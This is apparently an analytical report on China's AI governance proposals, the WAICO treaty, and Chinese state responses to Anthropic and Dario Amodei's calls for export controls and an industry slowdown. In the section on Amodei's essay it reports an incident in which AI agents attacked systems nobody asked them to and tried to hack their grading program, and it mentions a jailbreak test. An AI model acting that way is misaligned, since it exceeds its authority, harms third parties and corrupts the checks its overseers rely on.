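The initiative calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent and responsible in researching, developing and using military AI. This clause would apply to Beijing as much as to Washington, but it is the weakest of those relevant to supremacy because it names no weapon to give up and proposes no way to check compliance. Neither government could therefore show that the other had broken it.

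The clause on human control is closer to Western concerns. Under it, developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" and build systems that people can review, monitor and trace. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead partly to have time for such work. But Chinese officials may mean something different by control. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out in DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that the Chinese term can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that it effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A system that never contradicted the Party could be fully controllable in that sense and still be unsafe in the way that worried the delegates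 at Bletchley.

Finally, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This commits China only to talks, but it is a real alternative to Amodei's coalition of democracies. In the UN General Assembly every state has one vote, and developing countries are the majority.

### The 2025 action plan

China released its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The first three of its 13 points urge governments and companies to spread AI through the economy, including factories, farming and poverty relief. The ninth asks public services such as hospitals and schools to lead in using AI and to check their systems regularly.

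The plan's fourth point covers infrastructure, which the initiative did not mention. It calls for more clean power, networks, data centres and computing power, common standards for computing, and help for the Global South (the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America). The plan also devotes a separate point to open source, which had one phrase in the initiative, and proposes cross-border developer communities, shared technical documents and safety guidelines for open-source projects. Its sixth and seventh points deal with shared datasets and with the energy and water that AI consumes.

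The eighth point leaves the setting of technical standards to established bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, and calls on industry to help write them faster. The tenth, on safety, calls for risk assessments, tiered rules, shared information about threats and ways to trace misused AI services. The eleventh backs the UN's scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The twelfth calls on "leading countries in AI" to help others through joint laboratories, training, datasets and events that match suppliers with buyers. The last encourages companies and researchers to keep talking across borders.

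The plan is much less combative than the initiative. It does not mention monopolies, coercive measures, ideological lines or exclusive groups, and asks only that countries "reduce and remove technology barriers". It also drops the initiative's sentence on military AI. These omissions made the plan easier for other governments to accept, but they left out the contest that American advocates of a lead in AI care about most.

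The action plan also leaves out nearly all the details needed to check whether China, or anyone else, has carried it out. Most of its commitments begin with "we need to", but it doesn't specify who will pay, how much or by when. Some phrases leave room for the restrictions that Beijing criticises. The plan calls for an open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", but each government would decide what is sensitive, and Washington already says that advanced chips are. It also calls for data to move in a "lawful, orderly and free" way, and China's own limits on sending data abroad would meet the first two conditions.

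The safety point is weak in a similar way, because China proposes no level of danger at which a developer must stop and no inspector to decide when a system has reached it. A company could follow all 13 points and still build superintelligence as fast as it could. Beijing's alternative to American supremacy is mostly about who gets to use AI and who writes the rules, and includes little about how fast the leading countries should develop it.

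### Comparison with the American plan

The White House released America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China released its own. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report (Yao, 2026), summarises the US plan's three parts as faster innovation, AI infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. The US plan contains more than 90 actions for federal agencies, so Congress or a journalist can ask whether an agency has carried out the actions assigned to it.

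The two governments want many of the same things, including more electricity and data centres, faster adoption in industry, open models, and research into making AI safer and easier to understand. The American plan states its reasons more frankly, saying that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Beijing describes its own open models as a contribution to humanity, though both descriptions could apply to either country's models.

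The American and Chinese plans differ most sharply in their approach to other countries. Washington offers its full package of chips, models, software and standards to countries willing to join an American AI alliance. It wants allies to adopt matching export controls, and it promises to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including the UN organisations that Beijing relies on. It also orders studies of whether Chinese models repeat the Party's positions. Beijing's plan names no rival and invites all countries to take part.

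The comparison rather favours Beijing, though, because the American document is a domestic programme that also covers foreign policy, while the Chinese one is a diplomatic text for foreign readers. China states its competitive aims elsewhere, as in its 2017 AI plan. A reader who compared that plan with an American speech at the UN would get the impression that China was the country that wanted to win.

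### From a proposal to WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation on the day China released the action plan. Ma Zhaoxu of the foreign ministry said it would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. Xi promoted the idea at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in South Korea on 1 November 2025, as reported in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

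Representatives of 29 countries, most of them not heads of government, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists Foreign Minister Wang Yi for China, deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan, and a deputy chief of staff from the Kremlin. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

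SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 signatories. Sixteen are in Asia (SESEC counts Russia there), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). The larger ones include Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Vietnam, Ethiopia and South Africa. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the signatories together have nearly half the world's land and people, but China accounts for much of the population and Russia for much of the land.

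Hárs (2026) notes in *WAICO emerges* that the United States, every EU member, Japan, South Korea and Australia stayed out of WAICO. So did India, which he attributes partly to Pakistan's membership and partly to India's interest in European regulation. Thailand and Singapore did not sign either. Thailand's absence puzzles him because its relations with China are very good; its leader even attended the conference in Shanghai. Ten of 55 African states signed at first, which Hárs considers few given China's influence there.

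Li proposed WAICO in July 2025, five months before Washington launched Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. This timing does not support the claim, made by an analyst quoted in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026), that WAICO is China's answer to Pax Silica, though the two now compete for attention. They also overlap in membership. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. The day after the WAICO signing, its president came to Xi's conference and praised China's leadership in setting up the organization.

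WAICO's powers are modest. Völkerrechtsblog, a site for international lawyers, had carried a proposal for a much stronger body, one that could harmonise safety standards, monitor compliance and prevent a few actors from concentrating control of AI. Its author compared the need to the one that produced the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. The members of WAICO agreed to nothing of the kind. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who went through the treaty article by article, describes an organisation limited to civilian AI, with these functions:

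- matching members that need AI with those that can supply it;
- training and other help with building AI skills;
- coordinating members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards;
- scientific cooperation and support for open source;
- promoting global governance in line with the UN's work;
- working with other international organisations.

A Council of all members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council must first seek consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote of the members present and voting, provided two-thirds of all members attend. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and if only those 20 voted, 14 votes would be enough. China therefore has no formal veto and could in principle lose a vote in its own organisation. China's influence will come from hosting the headquarters in Shanghai and from having far more to offer than most other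 members.

Funding could add to that influence. Members pay annual contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. Magliveras adds that WAICO may accept funds from other governments, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from projects. The Council must approve outside funds, which may not distort the organisation's purposes. If other members agreed, Chinese technology companies could therefore pay for programmes that teach officials to use Chinese products.

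The treaty needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras warns that an organisation with only three working members would be a poor forum for making global rules, and that its future will be in doubt unless many more countries ratify. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership in August.

WAICO also stands outside the UN, although in 2023 China had spoken of discussing such an institution within the UN framework. Members pledge to respect the UN Charter and support the UN's work on AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Hárs observes that Guterres did not explicitly endorse WAICO, and the quoted remark only describes where it came from.

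### Xi's speech in Shanghai

The day after the signing, Xi opened the conference in person for the first time. He had made most of his earlier substantial remarks on AI in closed study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) asked other countries to keep AI open, keep it secure and controllable, respect the diversity of civilisations, and build common rules with the UN in an important role.

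He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others", complaints his spokespeople had been making about chip controls for years. He said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and that the world must avoid a "new historical injustice". He did not name the United States or mention hegemony. The speech was aimed at governments that have no frontier AI companies and little wish to take sides, so accusing Washington outright might have lost him support.

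The new element was safety. Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", which Arcesati, writing in DigiChina, identifies as Xi's first known mention of that danger specifically for AI. She doubts that he means what Western researchers mean by the term, which is a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. But he also distinguished "inherent" risks, which arise within the technology, from "secondary" risks, which follow from its use, and she thinks this may show concern about flaws in the models.

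Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, notes in the same forum that safety came up early in the speech. Chinese leaders used to mention it near the end, if at all. In Lu's view, Chinese officials saw the dangers of powerful models as remote while Chinese models were behind, and have become more attentive as those models approach the frontier. For now, Lu says, Beijing places only modest requirements on the underlying models and regulates mainly their applications. An essay that November in the Party journal Qiushi was far more explicit than the speech about the danger to humanity.

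Xi also made three pledges for the next five years. China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes and seminars. It will set up AI application centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). It will also enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that relies on AI. China's proposals had lacked figures since 2023, so other governments will now be able to check whether it delivers. The figures are small, however. The training pledge amounts to a thousand places a year for the whole developing world, and some of those are for seminars that may last only days.

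### What China has delivered

The clearest diplomatic result is a UN General Assembly resolution China drafted on helping countries build AI skills and infrastructure. The Assembly adopted it by consensus in July 2024, and Yao counts 143 states as co-sponsors or supporters. The vote came a year before the action plan, though Yao treats the resolution as a result of the plan. China had supported an American resolution on safe AI that March, and the United States supported the Chinese one, so the two governments could agree at the UN while Washington was tightening chip controls.

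The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue have also begun work, and the Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. China backed both in its action plan, but they come from the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, and would probably exist without the plan. The other official results that Yao lists are mostly texts, such as a statement on AI governance from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China, and an agreement to promote a China-ASEAN network on AI safety. China's planning agency added a collection of AI projects from more than 20 countries at the 2026 conference. WAICO has a treaty, signatories and a host city, but no projects of its own yet.

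Chinese companies have delivered far more than Chinese diplomats. According to Yao, Alibaba had released more than 400 open-weight models in its Qwen series by February 2026, publishing the weights, or trained numbers, that make each one work. Users of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had downloaded them over a billion times and made more than 200,000 versions of their own. Moonshot released another open-weight model, Kimi K3, as the Shanghai conference opened, and Chatham House notes that it costs much less to run than the leading American models. In *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, Zheng (2026) quotes Rogier Creemers, a specialist at Leiden University, who cautions that Chinese developers share their weights more readily than their source code.

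China's openly released models are probably the best evidence for Beijing's claim to provide public goods. A university in Kenya can use a strong model without asking permission or paying its maker, which it cannot do with the leading models from Anthropic or OpenAI. The companies' commercial reasons for releasing the models don't make them less useful, and neither does the fact that download counts don't show who benefits.

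Malaysia shows both the appeal and the drawback of relying on Chinese AI. Yao praises it as the first country in South-East Asia with a fully "sovereign" AI system, in which one local company runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips. Malaysia can keep and change the models whatever happens in Beijing, but it will need a Chinese supplier when it wants newer chips.

### Public goods or a bid for influence?

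Yao argues that China is turning AI from a resource that a few countries and companies control into a tool for development. The report recommends that Beijing attach no political conditions, let partners combine technologies from different countries, and avoid creating new dependence. The UN panel's first report supports the complaint about concentration, finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. But China is second with about 15%, which makes it an unlikely representative of countries that have very little.

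Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, gives a sympathetic view from outside China. He advises a ministry in Brazil, which joined WAICO. He compares WAICO with plans that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in the summer of 2026. In his account, Altman wanted a Washington-led forum to set global standards and make access to the technology depend on following them. Görgen objects that the companies were designing their own regulators, that no legislature had voted on their plans, and that poorer countries would bear many of the burdens without a say.

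The complaint about who gets to take part is fair, but he goes too far in presenting WAICO as the institution the world lacks. The American plans he criticises, at least in Amodei's version, include compulsory tests and a power to block dangerous models. WAICO has no comparable power over any model, including Chinese ones.

Critics see an attempt by China to set the rules for AI. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from a Slovak institute, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that Beijing wants to normalize "cyber sovereignty", by which he means each government's freedom to control information without interference from human rights law. WAICO could do this without replacing existing bodies, because officials who train and draft standards together will carry shared habits into the UN.

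The treaty gives Caster's argument some support, since its stated purposes include openness, fairness and safety but not human rights. By contrast, the Council of Europe (2026) has an AI treaty with human rights and democracy in its title, and the EU ratified it in May 2026. But the mechanism Caster describes is still a prediction. WAICO has not yet trained anyone or issued a standard, and Caster calls China's leadership more aspiration than achievement so far.

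Veronika Blablová, writing in the same collection, thinks WAICO is mainly a way to group projects that China already runs with individual countries, and that people misread it when they treat it mainly as a maker of norms. She expects Chinese rules to spread more with Chinese networks and models than through documents. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina, likewise describes WAICO as a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks its offer is better than those of China's earlier technology organisations, but wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced.

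*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) for Brookings, summarises a private discussion in July whose participants were the least impressed. Some called WAICO "more of an optics exercise", with few senior signatories and no clear commitments, and suggested that China had helped other countries more through open models than through diplomacy. They were right about the commitments, but their remark that few Africans took part was harsh even then, since a third of the founders were African.

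The same report contains a better explanation of why governments signed, which is that Beijing is offering the capacity building they asked for. Before the Geneva meeting, the UN received over 1,500 written submissions on what its Dialogue should discuss. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most of the others put safety first. Washington also gave governments a reason to look for a second supplier when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models for several weeks in June 2026. Even members of Pax Silica wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

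With these proposals, China seeks influence by giving other countries something they want, and there is little point in asking whether influence or help is the sincere aim. The American offer of chips and models to allies works in much the same way. The proposals are weaker as risk governance. Xi's new language on loss of control matters, and American negotiators can build on it, but neither the action plan nor WAICO would restrain a company that was about to build something dangerous.

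How far Beijing values openness for its own sake will become clearer when openness conflicts with its other interests. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in the CEIAS collection that free models leave Chinese companies with hardly any profit, and Schaefer notes that the most capable models are also the riskiest to give away. In Shanghai, Xi recommitted China to open source. A month later, Chatham House cited a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreign users keep downloading their models' weights. If Beijing stopped the downloads, countries that had built on Chinese models could still use the versions they have but wouldn't get new ones.

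## How have Chinese officials and state media answered lab leaders by name?

Chinese ministries mostly direct their complaints about AI at the American government and leave attacks on individual executives to state media. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has been the main target because his company cut off Chinese-owned customers in 2025 and asked Washington in May 2026 to hold Chinese AI back. That September he also called on the whole industry to slow down, while still keeping advanced chips away from China.

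### A sales ban and a policy paper

Anthropic did not offer Claude in China in 2025, but Chinese companies could still use it through subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. On 5 September that year, Anthropic stopped serving any organisation more than half owned by companies from China or another country it does not serve, wherever the organisation operated. It argued that Beijing could legally compel such firms to hand over data, and that they could use Claude to train rival models. Anthropic later said that Chinese labs still gained access through resellers. A year after the restriction, the commerce ministry's complaint about "overlord clauses" covered terms of this kind but did not name Anthropic.

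In May 2026 Anthropic turned its attention from its own customers to American policy. Its paper *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, when the company expects AI to be powerful enough to transform economies and armies. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, so China doesn't match 2028's new American models until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that lead to set the rules for advanced AI, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. In the second, Chinese models trail by only a few months. Beijing deploys them faster than America deploys its own, in both its army and its economy, and cheap Chinese data centres spread through the developing world.

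To get the first outcome, Anthropic asked American policymakers to do three things:

1. Close the gaps in the chip controls, which means stopping smuggling, Chinese labs' use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres, and sales of some chip-making equipment.
2. Restrict Chinese access to American models and punish distillation, perhaps with a law that makes clear it is illegal.
3. Promote American AI abroad, so that Chinese suppliers cannot win those markets on price.

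Anthropic's case depends on computing power. It cites an estimate that Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips, would produce only 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. More computing power lets a lab run more experiments and find better methods, so Anthropic expects an advantage in chips to grow into a lasting lead. It says Chinese labs have stayed close because they have talented staff, get hold of banned chips and distil American models. It also points out that executives at those labs complain of having too few chips. It adds that the people in China who call export controls futile seem mainly to be Party officials and state media.

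Anthropic wants America to lead in AI partly because, like Aschenbrenner, it thinks AI could let dictators repress people without relying on human enforcers. It cites Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. It also fears that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly. It says only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety results as of 2025. In an American government test, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks they would go best while America has a large advantage.

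The Chinese science ministry's newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, replied on 10 June with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). Its staff reporters called Anthropic's paper "inexplicably ill-timed", presumably because of Trump's visit to Beijing that spring. They said a technology company had no business advising Washington on how to contain China, and they had found job advertisements from Anthropic offering up to $295,000 a year for a geopolitical analyst. They read the paper as lobbying and said Anthropic wanted to make Chinese rivals look like copyists, have the US government hold those rivals back, and get official help with sales abroad.

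The reporters cited Anthropic's prices as evidence. Generating 50 million tokens with its models reportedly cost two to three times as much as with OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. The reporters advised Anthropic to cut its prices and stop hiring geopolitical analysts.

The price gap gives Anthropic a reason to fear Chinese competition, and all three of its requests would help its business. But the reporters wrote that they were "setting aside the merits of these proposals". They don't say whether banned chips and distillation keep Chinese labs close to the frontier, and they never mention Xinjiang or repression. They also wrote that Anthropic had urged tougher measures "rather than advocating dialogue and cooperation", which leaves out its support for safety talks. They could fairly have objected that Anthropic wanted to hold those talks from a position of superiority.

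The state broadcaster's social media account, Yuyuan Tantian (2026), discussed Amodei and his company, Anthropic, in a 30 August article that the newsletter Sinocism translated. It opened with Amodei's vision of a world where AI cures most diseases and people weep at the sight. It praised Anthropic's abilities, saying that Claude models held the top three places on leading international rankings and that 39% of the world's developers used Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Yuyuan Tantian then asked how a company so sure it was saving humanity had become a byword for "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony".

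The Chinese state account answered partly with American criticism of Anthropic, describing growing public opposition in the United States and intellectuals' worries about monopoly. It also cited a warning about Claude Code that China's industry ministry had issued that summer. The ministry said the tool had a security back door that could send users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, so it has a reason to check where its users are. That may explain why the tool would send such data, but not the lack of consent that the ministry alleged. The word "surveillance" was also useful to a Chinese state account because Anthropic had made the same charge against the Party in May.

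### Amodei's call to slow down

In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) describes the alarm that followed, including a petition to the US government from more than 1,000 AI workers. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

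Amodei said two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been speeding up the building of its own successors since about that summer. He feared this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked machines.

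Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. Each leading AI company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance. He did not propose halting training, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

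Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes and attacks passages in which Amodei writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. If they slow by more, he argues, China pulls ahead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects would run the safety risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if they escaped those risks, Amodei writes, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones.

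Amodei wanted to increase America's lead over China because a bigger lead would allow more caution. He asked Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling, remote use of foreign data centres and distillation. He believed these measures, if well executed, would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". Aschenbrenner had made much the same argument in 2024. From Beijing's perspective, they were asking China to fall further behind so that Americans could be careful.

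Amodei told CBS News the next day that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow down too. In the same interview, according to Shultz, he described his position on China as hawkish. The one agreement he thought the two countries could probably reach was a ban on using AI to make biological weapons for terrorism.

Two of Amodei's rivals backed him within hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right", and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would take similar steps. Neither remark endorsed everything Amodei wrote about China. President Trump rejected the slowdown but shared the wish to stay ahead. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that he called the effort to involve his government part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake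 America. Chinese commentators who treated the essay as American strategy were therefore half right, because Washington already restricted chip sales to China, though less tightly than Amodei wanted, but its president opposed the slowdown.

### The replies from Beijing

Global Times responded first, in an editorial on Sunday 13 September. According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the editorial said Amodei's essay looked like a text about safety but was "packed with containment provisions" and was really a "Cold War playbook" ("Cold War script" in some English reports). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that Global Times also accused Amodei of trying to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology and to shut China out of global AI governance.

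The second accusation does not fit the essay, since Amodei's third step is to coordinate with governments like China's. His critics could more fairly say that he offers Beijing a role in the safety rules but no chips. The editorial also made a safety argument, which is rare in these replies. It said that excluding China from innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". This is plausible, because Chinese labs that cannot learn from American mistakes may repeat them, and the consequences could reach other countries.

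The paper also ran a news report, which People's Daily Online, the Party's website, reposted as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The reporters counted 12 mentions of China in the essay. They quoted Xiang Ligang, a commentator on telecoms and technology policy, who called Amodei's rhetoric "inappropriate", "groundless" and "hostile". Xiang said Amodei contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown needs China's cooperation while trying to hold China back.

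Amodei's position can be consistent if, as Anthropic argued in May, Beijing would be more willing to bargain with a country well ahead of it. But this is a guess about how Chinese leaders would behave, and the export controls have so far given them a strong reason to build their own chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, an American institute, asked in an Associated Press report: if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

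Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told Global Times why he thinks AI companies talk about danger. Once people believe that AI will determine national security and the future of civilisation, he said, an AI company stops looking like an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure". He said politicians then give it more attention, investors value it more highly, and new competitors find it harder to enter the market. Liu added that people should still take the long-term risks seriously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to competition from Chinese open-source models.

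The report also drew heavily on Western critics, through the BBC, the Associated Press and The Atlantic. This is effective because it shows that suspicion of Amodei is not limited to China, but it can also mislead. Global Times presented The Atlantic as raising doubts about his motives, when the lines it quoted describe what sceptics would say about the essay, not the magazine's own view.

Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a reporter's question about the essay on 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper AI governance and serve nobody's interest, and that all parties should promote AI's "open and inclusive development". His quoted remarks do not name Amodei or Anthropic, or use the word "hegemony".

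It isn't clear what fear Guo had in mind. According to Xinhua, the question covered both the proposal to slow down and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. The Associated Press took Guo to mean the warnings about China, which seems more likely. If so, he didn't say whether AI companies should slow down or whether Chinese companies would join them.

The spokesperson had good reason to be vague. Reuters' report in The Straits Times says the two governments planned to discuss the risks of the most advanced AI in the middle of that month, and Xi was due to meet Trump on 24 September. Dismissing the danger or accepting a slowdown would have limited what Chinese negotiators could say. Chinese security officials were also voicing fears about AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main intelligence agency, had just published an article calling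 for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. An article that seems to be the same one accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. It appeared the day after Amodei's essay, too soon to be a considered reply.

### The investigation of 18 September

Global Times returned to the subject at greater length that Friday in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026). The article presents itself as an investigation and finds an "ulterior motive" of keeping control of the market. It mainly argues that the companies were not acting as if they believed their own warnings. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of about $2 trillion, and Amodei's essay came out the day after reports of those plans. Anthropic had also agreed to spend $35 billion with one supplier of computing power, $45 billion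 with another and more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. OpenAI had released a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September and then endorsed the slowdown.

Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the paper that the message suited a share sale because Anthropic could describe any slowdown in revenue growth as "responsible leadership". This is possible, but the paper does not consider another explanation for the timing. Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days earlier and set off a public panic, so the company's chief executive would have had to respond even without a share sale. A warning that the industry's products might soon take over the internet also seems unlikely to reassure investors.

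The complaint about spending is stronger. A company that wants to go slower does not obviously need so much more computing power, even allowing for its existing customers' needs, and Global Times could cite the Wall Street Journal's observation that Anthropic had not paused or slowed its own work. But Amodei had not promised a pause, so Global Times had judged him, within a week, by a standard he had not set himself. His one unconditional commitment was to admit outside evaluators, and in October Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit evaluator, had received such access. He was still arguing for restraint in a second essay, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed on 2 December in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

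Liu Dian, a researcher at Fudan University, made a more useful point. He said large companies can absorb the costs of safety tests and outside audits more easily than newcomers, so the rules would slow the leaders less than everyone else. This argument doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. The paper connects it with the economist George Stigler's theory of regulatory capture, which holds that industries seek regulation that protects them, and quotes David Sacks, the former White House official, making the same accusation. Amodei can reply that his first step applies only to companies at the frontier, which can afford it. But his limits on the pace of progress could still preserve the current ranking, keeping Chinese companies, among others, in second place.

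### Did the commerce ministry answer the essay?

According to one English-language report, a second ministry also replied. In the Next Web article *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, Stan (2026) wrote that the commerce ministry had called the essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". She took the quotation from a Global Times page of 14 September. The article's introduction adds that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal blog post as White House policy.

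The ministry was almost certainly talking about the American agencies' advisory on distillation rather than Amodei's essay. It answered the advisory on 9 September, three days before he published. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the ministry called the American announcements "another proof of the country's pursuit of technological hegemony and computing power monopoly". The two quotations are too similar to be a coincidence. The Associated Press, writing on the same day as Stan, mentions both the essay and the ministry's statement but links the statement to the advisory.

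Unless the ministry repeated itself nearly word for word within five days, Global Times was probably citing the older remark as background, and Stan mistook it for a new one. The mistake matters because it makes Beijing look less selective about its targets than it was. In both of its 2026 statements on hegemony, the commerce ministry was answering the American government. Global Times, a state-run tabloid, used the word against Amodei in the September exchange.

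### Rank, tone and the arguments left alone

In the September exchange, lower-ranking speakers used harsher language. Guo, speaking for the government, kept to general principles, while Global Times wrote of a Cold War and called the essay "hypocritical and short-sighted". The commerce ministry's statement of 9 September was an exception because it was both authoritative and angry. But it concerned a government action that might lead to sanctions, and the ministry ended by offering "constructive and professional discussions" as well as threatening to retaliate.

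The harshest response came from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher with no official standing. On 13 September he wrote on his personal blog that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as grave as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang (2026) reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, that the post spread widely and that Yicai, a state-owned business outlet, covered it sympathetically. DeepSeek did not endorse the post and, as far as Zhang could tell, did not ask Liu to take it down. Such anger can arise without an order from the propaganda authorities, though they did let the post stay up.

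At every level, the replies focus more on motive than on substance. Zhang thinks this is partly because political analysts in Beijing study America through company accounts and opinion polls, which is sensible, but often miss how sincerely some Americans hold their beliefs. She once told a Chinese acquaintance, who had worked around AI for years, that Amodei wants export controls because he prefers democracy and thinks AI will bring enormous power. The man was baffled that Amodei had no other reasons.

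Amodei's record supports her. He proposed denying chips to China in October 2024, three months before DeepSeek's R1 made American investors worry about Chinese competition, and long before Anthropic's share sale. Those pressures may have made him more insistent, but he had the idea before either of them. Even if profit were his only motive, his warnings could still be correct.

The replies engage much less with the warnings themselves. Guo did not mention the agents that attacked systems without being instructed to, or AI that speeds up the building of its successors. Global Times acknowledged in its investigation that "legitimate safety concerns around AI require global discussion", but then wrote mainly about market power. Amodei's claim that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies avoid was fairly easy to challenge. Shultz points out that Amodei gave no evidence that people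 in China are unconcerned, and that OpenAI had just admitted to six more cases of worrying behaviour by its models. A Chinese official could have added that Xi had called in July for measures "to forestall loss of control".

Chinese officials and state media find repression harder to address. To rebut Anthropic's account of Xinjiang, a state newspaper would have to repeat it, then either defend the surveillance or deny it. Science and Technology Daily wrote about the price of tokens instead. Avoiding the subject suits Beijing, but it leaves Anthropic's main moral reason for wanting a lead unanswered.

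Chinese speakers have a stronger case on chip restrictions. Amodei says openly that he wants to slow China's progress, so they don't have to prove a hidden purpose. But they still haven't said what China would do if the restrictions were lifted. Guo had the best opportunity to address Amodei's "toughest dilemma", whether China would slow down if America did, but he talked about openness.

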